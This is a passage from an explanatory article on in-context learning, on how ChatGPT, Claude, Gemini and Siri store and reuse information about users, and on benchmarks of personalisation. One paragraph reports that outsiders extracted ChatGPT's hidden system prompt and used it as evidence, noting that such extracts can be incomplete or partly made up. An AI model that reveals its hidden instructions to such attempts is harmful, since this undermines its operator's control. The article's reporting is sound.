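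Language models are less likely to lose in-context learning in this way, because much of what they need to predict in a new document, such as the name of a minor character in a story, can't be in their weights. The 2025 experiment gives some support to this, because in-context learning lasted when the new character was exactly the same image as one in the prompt, which made copying more reliable. The finding that in-context learning can disappear is still a warning to developers who train small models for a very long time, because a falling training loss doesn't guarantee that the model still learns from its context.

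### Random labels and reversed labels

Experiments on ordinary language tasks also test whether a model follows its examples or its training. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave 12 models, including GPT-3, examples of classification and multiple-choice tasks with randomly chosen labels. The models were only slightly less accurate than when the labels were correct. Accuracy depended more on whether the examples showed the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format of the answer.

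In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed every label in the prompt's examples, so that positive reviews were labelled negative and vice versa. Small models mostly kept to the ordinary meaning of the labels. Large models could follow the reversal, although they presumably had stronger priors from pretraining.

The results seem to conflict, but random labels and reversed labels are different evidence. Suppose that a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that "positive" has its usual meaning, and assumes that 90% of labels follow whichever rule is in force. Each ordinary label multiplies the odds by 9, and each reversed one divides them by 9. In a prompt with 16 random labels, about eight will be right and eight wrong, which leaves the odds at 1,000 to 1. The model then answers as it would have anyway, and its answers are mostly correct.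 Four reversed labels with no ordinary ones divide the odds by 6,561, which is enough to favour the reversed meaning. (The numbers are invented, and a careful reader of the random labels would also consider that they might be meaningless.)

A model's size matters because the model has to be able to act on the evidence in its context. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) found partly separate sets of attention heads for recognising a task and for learning it. The recognition heads attend more to the labels in the examples, which show what kinds of answer are possible even when they are assigned at random. The learning heads attend more to the new question and help match it to the right answer. Some of the top induction heads also ranked highly as recognition heads, which may explain why removing induction heads can hurt accuracy.

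Random answers in the examples do more damage on tasks such as translation or finding opposites, where the model isn't choosing between a few labels. Todd and colleagues tested GPT-J on questions that it answered correctly with proper examples. When the examples' answers were shuffled, it got only 39.1% right, so the pairing of question and answer clearly matters. With no examples it got 5.5%, so even wrong pairs helped it to recognise the format or the task.

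A user's own categories can resemble reversed labels. For example, a user might mark emails as "urgent" only if they come from her mother, and leave her employer's reminders unmarked. A model that only recognises the task will sort her mail by the usual meaning of "urgent". A model that can learn a new rule from her examples may get it right, if she gives it enough of them and they are consistent.

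### Many examples and the test of Bayesian consistency

Longer contexts can now hold hundreds or thousands of examples. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested this with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model did much better than with only a few examples on many tasks, including translation into languages with little training data. With enough examples, it also overcame expectations from pretraining, such as the usual meaning of sentiment labels, that a few examples had not changed. On some tasks, this method worked about as well as fine-tuning. Because of the same flexibility, a long context can also teach a model harmful behaviour.

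The order of the examples still affected the results, as in Xie and colleagues' experiments, and a good order for one type of mathematics problem was not always good for another. This sensitivity to order is hard to explain on the Bayesian account. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested the account more directly by checking whether the models' forecasts have the martingale property, meaning that they stay the same on average as evidence arrives.

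Falck and colleagues found violations of this property in three experiments. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data as a Bayesian predictor's should. They concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. The small Transformers trained on coins, by contrast, came very close to the exact Bayesian forecast. The difference may arise because word order matters in nearly all the text a language model learns from, so the model may treat the order of coin tosses as informative too. It would then fail the test for independent tosses while still combining evidence with expectations in a roughly Bayesian way. Falck and colleagues' findings mean that an assistant's confidence about a user's preference may not reliably indicate how much evidence it has.

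### Facts in the context and facts in the weights

An assistant's notes contain both facts and examples, so it matters whether a model can use a fact in its context as effectively as one it has learned through fine-tuning. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, using invented facts with made-up words so that the model couldn't have learned the answers in pretraining. They either placed the facts in the context or fine-tuned the model on them, then asked questions that required it to reverse a relation or draw a conclusion.

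Suppose a model is fine-tuned on the invented fact "Mirel supervises Tovan". It may complete this sentence correctly but fail when asked who Tovan's supervisor is. If the sentence is in its context instead, the model can usually answer questions in both directions. Lampinen and colleagues found that models generally drew such inferences more flexibly from information in context than from fine-tuning on the same information. However, fine-tuned models could sometimes reverse relations that belonged to a larger body of connected facts. Fine-tuning also worked better when the researchers had the model draw inferences from the facts in context and added those inferences to the training data.

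This comparison favours notes over training for a page of facts about one person. If a note says that a user's daughter is allergic to nuts, a useful assistant has to draw inferences from it when asked about birthday cakes, not just repeat it. The comparison is less informative about a user's whole email archive, which may not fit in the context, or about habits such as tone, which are hard to write down as facts. It also supplied the relevant information directly, whereas an assistant with many notes has to find the right one first.

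### Fitting a model to one person

A few examples are often enough for a familiar preference, but an unusual one or a private meaning may need many more. In both cases the wording can matter. Todd and colleagues tested their function vectors with 20 other layouts for the same kind of examples, using different labels and punctuation, for instance. With the examples' answers shuffled, accuracy across these layouts averaged 76.2% with a spread of 13.8 points, compared with 90.8% and 0.9 points for the original layout. The order of the examples also matters, so two users who want the same thing might get different results because one mentioned it earlier or phrased it differently.

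None of this changes the model permanently, since even a function vector is part of a temporary internal state that the model computes from the prompt. For an assistant to suit the same user next week, a person or program has to decide which of her examples or notes to keep, how to word them and where to place them in the new context.

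## How deployed assistants build up and reuse a record of the user

If a woman tells ChatGPT in passing that she likes Thai food, the remark may well affect its answer when she opens a new chat a week later and asks, "What should I have for lunch?" OpenAI's help page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives this example. The model's weights are the same in both chats, so other software has to carry the remark from one to the other.

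An assistant's record of a user usually starts with a short note. While replying to the first message, the model can also write a sentence such as "User likes Thai food" and pass it to a tool that stores it under the user's account. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) found many such notes in chat histories that ChatGPT users had exported. ChatGPT's tool is called "bio", and each entry links back to the message that led to it.

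When she opens the new chat, software adds the note to the model's context:

prompt = stored notes + new request

A real prompt also contains the company's general instructions and any earlier messages in the same chat. Once in the prompt, the note shifts the probabilities of the possible replies, as it did for the two people choosing a programming language. If the software leaves the note out, the remark has no effect, even though the company has stored it. A badly worded note, such as "User only eats Thai food", can also do harm, because it would rule out far more than she meant.

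### Choosing what goes into the prompt

The simplest design puts every note about the user into every prompt. With 200 notes of 20 tokens each, this adds 4,000 tokens to each request, which current models can easily handle. Every relevant note is included, but so are irrelevant ones, such as a note about Thai food when the user asks for help with a tax form.

Retrieval adds only the notes that seem relevant. In dense retrieval, a separate model turns each note and each request into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get vectors pointing in similar directions. If all the vectors have length 1, the dot product of two vectors measures their similarity. Suppose the lunch question becomes (0.8, 0.6), the note about Thai food (0.6, 0.8) and a note about a tax deadline (0.6, −0.8). The food note scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the tax note 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the software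 adds only the food note. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers. The prompt stays short however many notes there are, but the method can miss a note that matters for a less obvious reason. For example, if she has a job interview at one o'clock, she needs a quick lunch, but a note about the interview may score close to zero.

A running summary replaces separate notes with one description of the user, which a model rewrites at intervals to reflect new chats. This keeps the prompt short and lets the model drop outdated details. However, a detail left out of one version is lost from the next unless the software goes back to the original chats. A mistake can also survive many rewrites.

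An assistant can also write and edit its own notes during a chat. If the user's office moves, the model can correct the address in an existing note instead of adding a second, contradictory one, and then use the corrected address in the next chat. This works only if the model recognises which note the new fact affects.

### How the current products do it

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes called saved memories, which the model wrote only during conversations, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*. On 10 April 2025, ChatGPT also became able to draw on old chats, according to the forum notice *ChatGPT can now reference all past conversations* (2025). It did this using a background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming", which goes through a user's history and compiles what seems useful.

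OpenAI released a much-changed version of this process on 4 June 2026. It maintains a summary that the user can read and correct, and it revises entries as time passes, so a plan to visit Singapore in July becomes a record of a trip in July 2026. These revisions help with the problem, raised by the Bayesian account, that a model needs to know how old its evidence is. OpenAI had found that saved memories went stale and, as the technology site Thurrott reports, could contradict one another. On OpenAI's own tests, factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*.

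There are also more possible sources than before. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, user-written instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT looks for relevant material when this is likely to improve a response, and it may include remembered details, such as the user's location or diet, in a web search. Some answers have a list of sources below them, but OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete.

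OpenAI documents these sources and controls, but not the full text that the model receives. For instance, the help page does not specify whether every saved note goes into every prompt. Outsiders have tried to fill such gaps by getting ChatGPT to print its hidden instructions. Dash and colleagues use one of these extracts, published as GPT-5's, as evidence that the model is instructed not to store trivial, short-lived or sensitive details unless the user asks. OpenAI's FAQ, which they consulted in January 2026, supported the part about sensitive information. Claims based only on the extract are inferences, because a model can print instructions that are incomplete or partly made up.

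Anthropic introduced memory for Claude in 2025, starting with business customers (*Bringing memory to teams at work*). According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, this memory was a summary that software updated every 24 hours and supplied to every new chat outside a project, which is a separate workspace with its own memory. In August 2026 Anthropic moved most users to a different system, described in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. The model now writes short files on individual topics during the chat, so if a user mentions that a deadline has moved to September, the next chat starts with the new date. On paid plans, the model can also search past chats, and the search appears as a step in the conversation. Anthropic doesn't specify how many topic files go into each prompt.

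Google relies more on retrieval. Users of its assistant, Gemini, can type in facts for it to use (Google, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*). Google made a larger change on 14 January 2026, when it announced Personal Intelligence, an optional feature for paying subscribers in the United States that connects Gemini to their Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search data (Woodward, 2026, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*). By June, according to 9to5Google (2026), the spoken version, Gemini Live, could also use past chats and some connected apps.

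*Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants restaurants near their hotel on a coming trip. The model searches the user's email for the hotel booking and past restaurant reservations, then combines what it finds into a recommendation. Gemini 3 can take a million tokens of context, but a user's emails and photos often exceed that by orders of magnitude. Google therefore finds and condenses the relevant pieces, a method it calls "context packing". Woodward warns that the model might infer from hundreds of photos taken at a golf course that the user loves golf, when he only goes there for his son.

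Apple's new assistant, Siri AI, also searches material that the user already has. Apple (2026) announced in June that it would search messages, emails and photos, and would keep past conversations in a separate app that syncs through iCloud. It arrived with iOS 27, which was out by 18 September, when Klosowski (2026) published privacy advice in *How to Limit What Apple’s New Siri AI Can Access*. According to Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*, Siri draws on a "semantic index", which supports searching by meaning, and on whatever is on the screen. Requests too complex for a phone go to servers that, Apple says, do not retain user data. Before the release, MacRumors' *iOS 27* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Apple would limit what Siri's memory could keep and for how long.

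### What ChatGPT stored about its users

In a study presented at the ACM Web Conference 2026, Dash and colleagues audited the notes, called memories, that ChatGPT saves about its users. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Eighty regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, obtained theirs and donated it for research. Sixty-five of them had saved memories, 2,050 in total, or about 32 each. These memories came from 1,058 conversations containing 22,971 user messages, or roughly one memory for every eleven messages.

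The best-known finding is that ChatGPT created 96% of the notes without being asked. To measure this, the researchers searched each triggering message for expressions such as "remember", "save" and "add to memory", and found them in only 84 cases. This search probably missed some requests, since a message like "From now on, answer in French" contains none of the expressions listed in the paper. The listed expressions are also all in English, while 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. But even if there were five times as many requests, ChatGPT would still have created about 80% of the notes without being asked.

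OpenAI later said that saved memories relied on "strong cues", such as an instruction to remember a trip. This is compatible with the audit only if a plain statement can also be a cue. Apparently it can, since the FAQ that Dash and colleagues consulted included an example in which ChatGPT saved a memory after a user wrote "I prefer work life balance".

GPT-4o classified 28% of the notes as containing personal data under the GDPR, and 7% as containing data in its specially protected categories, most often about health. The notes of 35% of participants included health information. These percentages are rough, because two of the researchers labelled a sample of 100 notes and agreed with GPT-4o only 74% of the time. The 28% may also be too low, because the GDPR defines personal data as any information about an identifiable person, so even "User likes Thai food" probably qualifies when attached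 to a named account.

The finding that 52% of notes contain psychological information can make the notes sound more intimate than they are. Some were intimate, such as those about loneliness or a fear of failure. But 73% of the psychological notes, or about 38% of all notes, recorded a desire, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals. An assistant could hardly personalise its answers without such notes.

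Most notes were accurate. GPT-4o rated 77% as stated or paraphrased from what the user had written and 14% as logical inferences. The other 9% had weak support or none. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored that the user liked Nirvana. Some of the unsupported notes may have come from uploaded files, which GPT-4o couldn't check. The paper's headline accuracy figure, 84%, is less informative because it is the average share of a note's words that appear anywhere in the user's history, including earlier notes, and common words would often match by chance. The share was 47% when notes were compared only with the message that triggered them.

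Garimella is conducting a larger audit, *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, which has collected exports from more than 1,200 users and found 12,112 memories belonging to 766 of them. That is about 16 each, half the average in Dash and colleagues' study, which may have attracted heavier users because it required participants to have had at least 100 conversations.

Both audits count separate saved memories, a system OpenAI now calls "legacy". Dash and colleagues collected their data before the June 2026 redesign, so their percentages don't describe the current background summary. If anything, users now initiate even less of the record, because the new process doesn't depend on their asking. The record is also harder to audit. OpenAI says the summary may leave out details that ChatGPT can still use, and a count of saved notes would miss anything ChatGPT takes directly from an old chat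 or an email.

### Correcting and deleting the record

The same fact can appear in a chat, in a note made from that chat and in an email, so deleting one copy may not stop the assistant from using it. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a saved memory from ChatGPT completely to delete both the note and the chat where they first shared the information, then check their files and connected apps. The company may keep logs of deleted notes for up to 30 days. The option "Don't mention this again" makes the information less likely to come up but doesn't delete its source.

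Deleting a Claude chat used to remove its contents from the summary within 24 hours, but Anthropic now keeps the related notes until the user deletes those too. To remove information from Gemini, a user must delete the chats and also disconnect the app that contains it. Google explains that the assistant could otherwise find the information again in the remaining source. According to *Apple Keeps Your Siri AI Conversations* (Adorno, 2026), Siri users can delete conversations one at a time or in groups. This presumably leaves the emails and messages that Siri searched.

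Companies can also stop an assistant from writing some notes. By default, Anthropic's Claude doesn't save notes on sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics. Users can allow these notes, for example so that recipes take account of a gluten allergy, but Claude still won't save government ID numbers, criminal history or immigration status. Dash and colleagues propose a tool that would suggest rewording a message before the user sends it. It would suggest changing "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?", which asks for the same help without revealing whose problem it is. In a test with 36 messages, two of the researchers judged that rewording preserved the usefulness of the answer in about nine cases out of ten.

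None of these steps removes information already in a model's weights. OpenAI may train on personal users' chats and remembered information unless the users opt out. Google doesn't train directly on a user's inbox or photo library, but Venkatachary says it does train on prompts, responses and the "summaries, excerpts and inferences" used to produce those responses. A detail from an email could therefore enter the training data indirectly, although Woodward says Google first filters or obscures personal data.

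### Training the weights for each user

Such training improves one model for everybody. A provider could instead train some weights for each user, which none of the four companies describes doing in these documents. The usual method would be a small adapter. Training leaves a large matrix of weights W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + B·A

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096, the adapter has 65,536 weights, or 1/256 as many. The company keeps one copy of W for everyone and a separate B and A for each person.

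Developers could set those numbers with the preference training they already use to fit models to the tastes of paid raters, although a single user makes far fewer choices between replies than the raters do. With continual learning, the provider would keep updating the weights as new conversations arrived, but the new training could damage what the model learned earlier.

| | Notes in the context | A separate adapter for each user |
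|---|---|---|
| Cost | A few kilobytes of storage, but the model processes the notes again with each request | About 35 megabytes for a model the size of GPT-3, if the adapter has a ten-thousandth as many weights, plus a training run for each update |
| Privacy | Anyone with access to the store can read them | Nobody can read it as text, but the model may reproduce details it has memorised |
| Reversibility | The user can edit or delete a single fact | Deleting the whole adapter is easy, but removing one fact may require retraining |
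| Inspection | The user can read the notes, but not see how the model used them | Only tests of the model's answers reveal what it has learned |

At 35 megabytes each, adapters for 100 million users would take up 3.5 petabytes, compared with 400 gigabytes for notes of four kilobytes each. Smaller models would narrow the gap. Notes are also easier to move between assistants. Anthropic offers an experimental way to import them, and Willison quotes a prompt for listing everything an assistant has stored about a user. An adapter works only with the model it was trained for, so the provider would have to train new adapters whenever it replaced the model.

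One argument for training the weights anyway is that context has limits. Many habits are hard to describe in a note. "Prefers a dry tone" captures little of how someone writes, whereas training on a thousand of their emails might capture much more. Those emails could also be too long to include in every prompt, whereas an adapter trained on them adds no text to the prompt. An assistant that only rereads its notes also may not get better at a recurring task with practice, the way a human colleague would.

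These arguments are reasonable, but the evidence so far doesn't show that context has reached its limit. Venkatachary's point about the size of personal archives is a reason to select material well, and Google uses it that way. Agarwal and colleagues found that hundreds of examples in the context could match fine-tuning on some tasks. Lampinen and colleagues found that models generally drew inferences more flexibly from facts in context than from facts they were fine-tuned on.

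Dash and colleagues' audit includes a small comparison of the two methods, in which three open models imitated ChatGPT's note-writing, either from ten examples in the prompt or after fine-tuning on about 87. For users who wrote mainly in English, they scored how close the notes were in meaning to ChatGPT's, with 1 as a perfect match. Fine-tuning made little difference to Qwen2.5 (0.68 with examples in the prompt, 0.70 after fine-tuning) or Gemma 3 (0.62 and 0.59), but it helped GPT-OSS considerably (0.49 and 0.65). Because the models were imitating ChatGPT rather than adapting to a particular person, this is only indirect evidence about personalisation, but it suggests that the better method may depend on the model. A provider could also use both, with an adapter for a user's writing style and notes for the facts about her life, which she is more likely to need to correct.

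## Benchmark results on how well assistants follow a user's preferences over time

An assistant can have an accurate note about its user and still fail to use it. Benchmarks of personalisation therefore test several abilities, and a model that is good at one may be poor at another.

The simplest ability is recalling a fact. In *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a simulated user asking for help with car insurance mentions that she has just bought a car, which the assistant may need to recall weeks later. Applying a preference unprompted is harder. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces the PrefEval benchmark and gives the example of a user who writes "I don't like jazz" and later asks for travel tips for New Orleans. Many of the usual recommendations would be wrong for her, even though she doesn't mention jazz again.

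Sometimes the user never states the preference. In RealPref, a benchmark from *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026), one user is willing to try a gym, later says he can't stick to it, and finally joins a dance class that "feels great". The assistant has to combine all three conversations to work out what he likes. Preferences also change. In PersonaMem, a benchmark from *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a user says she likes pizza and later discovers a gluten allergy, so the assistant should stop relying on the earlier remark when she next asks where to eat.

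### Predicting ratings from past behaviour

LaMP, an early benchmark for personalised language models, tests prediction from a person's record instead of conversation. Its tasks include tagging films, writing headlines, paraphrasing tweets in the user's style and predicting how the user will rate a product (*Reasoning Meets Personalization*, 2025).

The rating task resembles product recommendation. If a customer gave two light tents five stars and a heavy one two stars, software finds these reviews and adds them to the context. The model should predict a low rating for another heavy tent, even if most buyers rate it highly. A new review can change the next prediction without retraining the model. *Reflective Personalization Optimization* (2025) describes a version of LaMP called the time split, in which developers train on users' early histories and test on their later behaviour.

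*Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (2024) reports that selecting relevant items from a user's history improved results on all seven LaMP tasks compared with a model without personal information. The gains ranged from 1.0% to 33.8% and averaged 15.3%. Predicting a rating is easier than making a recommendation because the model judges one given product and doesn't have to search a catalogue.

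### Preferences the user has stated

PrefEval contains 1,000 pairs, each with a user's preference and a later question chosen so that an ordinary answer would probably violate that preference. Each preference appears in three forms, one stated outright and two revealed in dialogue. Zhao and colleagues separated the preference from the question with up to 100,000 tokens of unrelated conversations between real people and chatbots.

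After ten such turns, or about 3,000 tokens, most models followed a stated preference less than 10% of the time. They could still find the preference, but usually didn't apply it to a new request without a reminder. On questions about restaurants, adding one sentence that reminded the model to consider the user's preferences raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 7% to 91% and o1-preview's from 50% to 98%. These models date from 2024. A memory feature probably has some of the same effect as the reminder, because it lists the preference among notes about the user.

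PersonaMem also shows a gap between recalling a preference and using it. Jiang and colleagues wrote timelines for 20 simulated people, turned them into more than 180 chat histories, and had 15 models choose the best of four replies to each question. With histories of up to 128,000 tokens, the top three models (GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 1.5 Flash) were right 52% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

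The 15 models averaged 72% accuracy at recalling why a preference had changed, but only 43% at making a recommendation that fitted the current preference and 36% at applying a reason to a new subject. In one question of this last type, a user likes her yoga class because it has a fixed weekly schedule. When she has no time to cook, the right reply suggests weekly meal deliveries. When users asked for something they hadn't tried before, accuracy was 18%, worse than guessing. The models may have chosen replies that sounded personal because they repeated something from the history.

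### Preferences the user never states

In *PersonaMem-v2*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 users who reveal most of their preferences while asking for something else. For example, a user may ask for help polishing an email that mentions what she likes to eat. GPT-5-Chat scored 45.6% on multiple-choice questions and 46.2% on open-ended ones.

Across the OpenAI models tested, accuracy was 48.9% when a preference fitted a stereotype of the user, 41.6% when it was neutral and 33.0% when it contradicted the stereotype. This resembles the Bayesian example in which users with unusual preferences get worse service at first, although here the history already contained evidence of the preference. Accuracy was 17.5% on questions that required distinguishing someone else's preference from the user's own. For example, a user who asks for vegetarian recipes for a visiting friend might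 get vegetarian suggestions for herself.

RealPref varies how clearly the user expresses a preference. Guo and colleagues created 100 simulated users with 1,300 preferences in total. They expressed each of the 1,000 original preferences in four ways, from a direct statement to experiences spread over several chats. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the models' free-form answers. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did clearly better than the other models, but their scores fell most noticeably as the preferences became less explicit.

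The newest model in the study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, came out as a preview in April 2026. In repeated runs on 30% of the items, it got 67.9% of true-or-false questions right, compared with 81.5% for GPT-5 mini and 50% for guessing. The study doesn't include the flagship models released since then, so it doesn't measure what the best current assistants can do.

The two studies of unstated preferences seem to disagree about why models fail. When Guo and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite only the relevant conversation, it chose the right option about 96–97% of the time, nearly as often as people did, so the inference was easy once the model had the right passage. PersonaMem-v2, however, found no significant gain from removing irrelevant conversations to shorten the history from 128,000 to 32,000 tokens, and concluded that reasoning was the main obstacle. Both may be right about their own tests.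 A history of 32,000 tokens is still a lot to search, and a hint inside an email about another subject is easier to overlook than a complaint about the gym.

### Whether more history helps

More use can make an assistant better or worse at following a user's preferences. Each conversation can add useful information about the user, but it also adds text that can make the relevant information harder to find. Most benchmarks mainly measure the second effect, because researchers keep the relevant facts the same and add unrelated text.

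LongMemEval has 500 questions, each with a history of about 115,000 tokens in the standard version. Wu and colleagues compared models' answers when given the full history with their answers when given only the relevant sessions.

| Test | Model | Less text | More text |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrefEval, restaurants, no reminder | o1-preview | 50% (3,000 tokens) | 14% (103,000 tokens) |
| PrefEval, restaurants, with reminder | o1-preview | 98% (3,000) | 98% (103,000) |
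| PrefEval, restaurants, with reminder | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91% (3,000) | 5% (103,000) |
| LongMemEval | GPT-4o | 87.0% (relevant sessions only) | 60.6% (115,000) |
| PersonaMem | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52% (128,000) | 45% (1 million) |
| PersonaMem | Llama 4 Maverick | 43% (128,000) | 28% (1 million) |

The PersonaMem comparison is less controlled than the others because its longer histories differ from the shorter ones in more than length. Most models still score much lower on the longer histories, but o1-preview stays at 98%, so the drop isn't inevitable.

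Scores also depend on where the preference appears in the context. At a total length of 142,000 tokens, Guo and colleagues found that scores fell further when much of the unrelated text came after the preference than when it was mixed into the earlier history. In PersonaMem, average accuracy was 74% when the user had last mentioned the preference one session earlier. It fell to 35% at ten sessions but recovered to 60% at seventeen, which fits a known tendency of language models to use information in the middle of a long context less well.

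PrefEval provides some evidence that extra information helps assistants follow a user's preferences. Claude 3 Sonnet followed a user's first preference more often when the user also stated preferences on other subjects. In another test, adding a conflicting preference before the original one improved adherence to the original more than adding an unrelated preference did. Zhao and colleagues suspect that mentioning preferences repeatedly draws the model's attention to all of them.

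An assistant can become more useful overall while becoming less reliable about any single preference. In an invented example, its record of the user after ten chats covers 20% of the requests for which personal information would help, and it uses that information correctly 80% of the time. It personalises 0.20 × 0.80 = 16% of these requests well. After 100 chats, the record covers 60% of them, but the assistant uses it correctly only half the time, so it personalises 30% well. These benchmarks don't test whether this happens, because they don't measure both percentages for the same users as their histories grow.

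### Shorter records and better search

A short, well-chosen record should avoid some of the accuracy lost with long histories. In PersonaMem-v2, Jiang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to keep a running summary of each history in at most 2,048 tokens, without seeing the question it would later be asked. It scored 55.2% on multiple-choice questions and 60.7% on open-ended ones, compared with 53.8% and 56.0% for the same base model trained to read the full 32,000-token history. Both models beat GPT-5-Chat, but they had been trained on 18,000 questions of the same kind.

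Condensing a chat history can also remove details needed to answer a question. Wu and colleagues found that reducing chats to individual facts lowered overall accuracy, although it helped with questions that drew on several sessions. In August 2024, they also tested ChatGPT by entering short histories through its website and asking 97 questions. With GPT-4o, ChatGPT answered 57.7% correctly, compared with 91.8% when GPT-4o read the whole history directly. ChatGPT's memory tended to overwrite important details as the conversations continued. OpenAI has changed the system substantially since then.

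Whether it is better to retrieve old messages or extracted facts seems to depend on how the user expressed the preference. In PersonaMem, GPT-4o did better with retrieved messages than with Mem0, a system that stores facts extracted by a language model. In RealPref, Guo and colleagues scored answers from 1 to 5 on how well they reflected awareness of the user's preference. When the user stated the preference directly, message retrieval scored 4.45 and Mem0 scored 4.48. When the preference emerged over several chats, message retrieval scored 3.70 and Mem0 scored 4.29, probably because no single message contained the whole preference.

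Xiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *AlpsBench* that memory systems improved recall but did not reliably make responses fit the user's preferences. *KnowMe-Bench* (2026), which uses autobiographical narratives, similarly reports that retrieval mainly improved factual accuracy, but errors persisted on questions about people's motives and principles.

### Preferences that have changed

Searching by relevance can't distinguish a current note from an outdated one. If a user moves from Leeds to York, the old note about where she lives is still highly relevant when she asks for a dentist. *PACMI* (2026) makes this point and adds that old notes shouldn't simply disappear, because they can still be useful. The user who moved might later ask which dentist she used in Leeds.

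The benchmark Memora tests how often assistants rely on outdated information. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *From Recall to Forgetting*, published in July in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*. According to Genies' *When Memory Spans Months*, Memora simulates ten professionals over periods ranging from weeks to three months and records which facts are valid before and after every session. Its scoring method, Forgetting-Aware Memory Accuracy, deducts credit when an answer depends on a fact that no longer holds. A plain recall test could miss the fault in an answer that gives the user's new address but recommends a dentist near the old one. Uddin and colleagues tested four language models and six memory systems, and found frequent reuse of invalid memories and only marginal improvements from the memory systems.

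In *STALE* (2026), which has 400 scenarios and 1,200 questions, models that recognised an outdated memory did not always act on the new information. They were also easily misled by questions that assumed the old facts still held, such as a request for next week's running plan from someone who has just broken a leg. They had particular difficulty when one change affected other facts about the user. *MEME*, by Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, also tests how models handle such changes. For instance, when a user moves to another city, her commute and nearest gym change too, even if she mentions neither.

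A memory system has to find old notes before it can edit them to reflect new information. In one experiment in *StaleBench* (2026), the model GLM-4.6 decided which notes to rewrite or delete, and a reader model answered 98.0% of questions correctly. When new notes used a short form of a name, the search often missed the older note with the full name, and the reader's accuracy fell to 81.3%. *StaleBench* also warns that a memory system's behaviour can change between minor releases, so a score is meaningful only for a stated version.

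When a preference shifts gradually, the system has to decide how much weight to give recent behaviour. *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2026) combines the average of a recent window with a long-running average in which older signals count for less. The long-running average has the form

mₜ = α·xₜ + (1 − α)·mₜ₋₁

where xₜ is the latest signal and α is the weight it receives. Suppose a request for a short answer counts as +1, a request for a long one counts as −1, and α is 0.2. After many requests for short answers and then two for long ones, m has fallen from 1 to 0.28 and still favours short answers. The average of the last three signals is −0.33. Weighting the two equally gives about −0.03, which slightly favours long answers. The method improved the output of all five baseline systems in tests on long conversations.

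### Training a model to follow preferences

Zhao and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with retrieval on the same data. They trained Mistral 7B on good answers from 80% of PrefEval's topics and tested it on the remaining 20%. Without a reminder, the fine-tuned model followed preferences better than the original model did with retrieval. The benefit of training with 10 unrelated turns between the preference and the question carried over to conversations with 70.

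Zhao and colleagues trained one model for all users, as did Jiang and colleagues in PersonaMem-v2, and each user's preferences still came from the context. Training improved how the models used those preferences, so these results don't show that each user should have a personal set of weights. To compare in-context personalisation with per-user fine-tuning, researchers would have to train an adapter on one person's history, give another copy of the model the same history in its context, and test both on what that person did next. LaMP's time split would suit this experiment.

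### Simulated users and automatic judges

Language models wrote most of the preferences and conversations in these benchmarks, and people often checked them. Simulated users reveal a fixed list of preferences on schedule, whereas real users may be inconsistent, joke, or not know what they want. *CloneMem* (2026) broadens the material to diaries, social media posts and emails covering one to three years, and current memory methods also performed poorly on it.

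Multiple-choice questions can make a model look better than it is. Without seeing any history, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose the right option in RealPref 56.3% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. If a user dislikes something, the three wrong options often share the disliked feature, so the right one stands out. Free-form answers avoid this problem, but a language model usually has to judge them. In PrefEval, a manual check of 200 judgments found errors in 5%. In RealPref, the judge's scores on 100 answers had a correlation of 0.88 with a person's. These checks support using automatic judges to compare models, but they test only whether the judge applied the scoring rules as a person would.

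The scoring rules can reward answers that a user wouldn't want. RealPref's awareness score gives the lowest mark to an answer that doesn't mention or reflect the preference, and higher marks require stating it correctly. An assistant that recommended the right restaurant without saying that it remembered the user's tastes could therefore lose points. In one PersonaMem example, a user mentions eating at an Italian restaurant, and the expected reply points out that she now prefers Mediterranean food.

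Guo and colleagues also included unhealthy preferences, such as liking late-night fast food, so that models couldn't score well by giving everyone sensible advice. This makes the test of preference-following fairer, but it also means an assistant could get a perfect score for alignment by recommending fast food to someone who would have been better off with a different suggestion.

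## Controlled tests of how stored user information changes behaviour

Researchers compare a model's answers to the same request with and without information about the user to find out when the model should have ignored the user's preferences. A benchmark that rewards a model for following those preferences can't show this.

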